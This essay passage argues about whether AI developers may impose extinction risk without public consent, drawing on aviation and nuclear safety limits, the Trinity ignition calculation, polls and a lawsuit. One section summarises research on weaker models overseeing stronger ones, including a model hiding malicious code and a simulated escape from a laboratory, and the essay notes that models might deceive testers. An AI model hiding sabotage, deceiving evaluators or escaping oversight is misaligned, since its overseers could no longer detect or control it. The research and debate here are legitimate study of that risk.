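Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Comparing these risks takes care because regulators measure them in different units. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives American limits of a 1 in 100,000 fatality rate per flight hour for aircraft and a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage for nuclear reactors.

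Comparing AI with aviation by hourly risk is misleading because passengers are at risk only while they fly, while AI would endanger everyone during every hour of the decade. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1.2 in a million per hour, or one-eighth of the aviation limit. The table makes a fairer comparison by using a person's total risk over ten years, assuming 20 hours of flying a year. It also includes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for people who live near a reactor.

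| Risk | Limit or goal | Total over ten years | How many times larger 10% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal flight | 1 in 100,000 per hour | 0.2% | 50 |
| Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per year | 0.1% | 100 |
| Prompt death of a reactor's neighbour in an accident | 5 in 10 million per year | 0.0005% | 20,000 |

The first two rows make the regulators look more tolerant than they are. The flight figure is close to the US target for small private planes, whereas airliner designers must show that any failure that would cause a crash is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Core damage may not kill anyone, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. The third row is therefore the best comparison for a bystander, though it concerns the death of one person in an accident that the rest of the world would survive.

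Medicine has no single limit on acceptable risk. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew a rotavirus vaccine after it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants, though doctors could usually treat the obstruction. Doctors also offer some leukaemia patients transplants that can kill more than one in ten of them. This risk is acceptable because the patient is already very ill, understands the danger and agrees to it. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery relies on the patient being ill but leaves out the patient's consent.

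Regulators also expect the company to show that its product is safe, and Häggström wants AI developers to do the same before they release a model. He doubts that their current tests can show this. No set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a capable model might deceive its testers. Staff also have to run the model to test it, so some of the danger begins before they have the results. A regulator would probably not license a reactor if its head of safety said there was no plan yet for controlling it, as Hubinger said of superintelligence.

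### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Scientists had considered a risk to the whole world before, in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy, which would heat more air and spread the reaction around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. In an interview with Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled working on the problem and finding the reaction incredibly unlikely. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the meeting with Compton to July 1943, but Bethe's account places it before Oppenheimer took charge of Los Alamos.

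Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later made a more careful calculation. The fire could spread only if the fusing nuclei released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away. They chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger and still found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion released it. The lowest ratio of loss to gain they reported was about 1.6 to 1, at a temperature that none of the bombs then under consideration could produce.

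Their report nevertheless ended by calling for further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. Häggström finds it disturbing that the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, went ahead anyway in July 1945. He sees the same attitude in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources but called for more research into such risks. But the physicists' report dates from 1946, after the test. Bethe said the answer was already absolutely clear by the time of Trinity. That day he worried instead that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

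The three-in-a-million figure is the best-known number in this story and the least reliable. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton, because ignition was impossible, not just improbable. An article in Nautilus raises doubts about how much of her interview with Compton took place, because many of the quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

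Bethe (1946) was already responding to "much public discussion" of the fear, so Buck didn't invent it. But the physicist H. C. Dudley used her number to revive the alarm in 1975, and later writers have accidentally changed the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give it as three in 100,000, which is 90 times Horgan's figure.

If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, a 10% risk is about 33,000 times that limit. Buck also quotes him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk the end of mankind. On that view, even the fear of losing a race to Hitler wouldn't have justified a serious risk of extinction, so the fear of losing one to a rival AI company certainly wouldn't. Still, the episode is a precedent for checking a risk but not for asking permission to impose it, since the project was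 secret and its leaders didn't consult the people of New Mexico, let alone the rest of the world.

### A Compton constant for AI

Engels and colleagues, including the physicist Max Tegmark, argue for a comparable calculation about AI. They call the probability that humans lose control of superintelligence the "Compton constant". To begin estimating it, they had stronger models play against weaker ones in four games. In one, the stronger model hides malicious behaviour in a program and the weaker model looks for it.

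They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed. They considered a gap of 400 points on the chess rating scale, which gives the stronger player odds of 10 to 1. The best chain would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game, where guessing gets 50%, and only 9% of the time in a simulated escape from a laboratory.

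These figures come from simple games in which researchers told the models to misbehave, so nobody should use them as a p(doom). The physicists could rely on known laws to rule out the worst case, and AI researchers have nothing similar. But the paper makes a useful point about repeated risks. If each new generation of AI brings a probability p of losing control, and a new generation arrives every τ years, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

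τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

years. With one generation a year and a 10% risk each time, that takes 6.6 years. At three in a million, it takes about 231,000 years.

AI companies can best attempt such a calculation because they have access to their own unreleased models. Publishing it would let outsiders challenge its assumptions. But a company that calculated a risk of 10% would still need someone's permission to take that risk.

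### Asking the public

Häggström thinks permission should come from democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2026 he went further and wrote that it would be reasonable to ask for consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. No existing institution could hold such a vote.

Even if two thirds of the world agreed, about 2.7 billion people would face the risk without having accepted it. Children, who have the most years to lose, presumably couldn't vote. Majority approval would therefore not be informed consent in Hansson's sense. It would give the decision the kind of authority a democracy has when it builds a nuclear power station or goes to war, which is weaker than a patient's consent to surgery but much stronger than approval by a company's own board.

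Recent polls give builders little reason to assume they have the public's approval. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

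Neither result shows that people refuse the risk. Someone can be concerned about extinction and still want the cures, or want slower progress without wanting it to stop. Americans are only about 4% of humanity, and people in poorer countries may have more to gain. Pollsters would learn more by asking how large a risk of extinction people would accept, in return for what, and after how long a delay.

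### Newport's charge

Newport thinks the builders are doing wrong by their own account. Anthropic's researchers say their technology could kill everyone and that they may be unable to prevent it, yet they keep developing it. Newport doesn't share their belief, because he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but his moral charge depends only on their believing it. Someone who pulls the trigger of a gun aimed at a crowd, believing it may be loaded, does wrong even if the gun turns out to be empty.

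Newport exaggerates when he says they declared that they had no interest in stopping. Hubinger's post contained no such declaration, and many Anthropic employees had already signed the July letter on slowing AI development. Newport wants companies to stop strengthening agents that run for days without supervision and have powerful hacking tools, not to halt AI development in general. He thinks companies would lose almost nothing by doing this, which seems optimistic because customers increasingly want agents that can work alone.

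A builder can reply that her company makes the world safer by competing with more reckless ones. In the earlier example, a careful laboratory's entry into the race lowered the total risk from 20% to 18%. People who believed those figures would probably want it to join. But 3 of the remaining 18 percentage points come from the chance that its own system causes the catastrophe, and 3% of humanity is 240 million people. Someone who thinks it is worse to kill than to fail to prevent a killing could still object. The laboratory is also relying on its own opinion that it is the careful one, and it should at least let outsiders check that before it claims to act on everyone's behalf.

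On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings are good evidence that the leaders knew of a possible danger, but weaker evidence of how large it is, for the same reasons that any p(doom) is unreliable.

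### The deaths that a delay would allow

Bostrom and others reply that stopping would also lead to deaths, and nobody has consented to that either. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, everyone who died waiting for it would have grounds to object to the delay.

This reply works better against a ban than against a resignation. An engineer who resigns doesn't kill the people who die of cancer that year, and most people think a duty not to kill is stricter than a duty to rescue. A government that bans the technology also prevents other people from attempting the rescue, so it owes the sick a justification. It might persuade voters by pointing out that, as with Buterin's four-year delay, a fairly small cut in the risk of extinction can save more lives than are lost by waiting. Neither choice has everyone's consent, which is a reason to let the public decide rather than leave the decision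 to whoever is already building.

### Punishing candour

If frank warnings become evidence in court, company lawyers will tell researchers to stop giving them. The public would then know less about the danger, and the firms that had said the least would look the safest. Häggström, who is otherwise very critical of Amodei, praises his courage in speaking openly about the risks. Meta is among the defendants even though its chief AI scientist in 2024 put the chance of extinction below 0.01%, which suggests that playing down the risk doesn't fully protect a company.

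American courts have faced a similar problem with repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair as proof that the shop was negligent, because allowing this would discourage repairs. Lawmakers could protect researchers' risk estimates in the same way and still hold companies responsible for what they build. They could also require every frontier developer to publish its own estimate and the evidence behind it, so that no company could gain an advantage by keeping quiet.

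Such protection should cover the warning but not the conduct it describes. A driver who tells his passengers that the brakes may fail treats them better than one who says nothing, but he still shouldn't drive off before they get a chance to get out.
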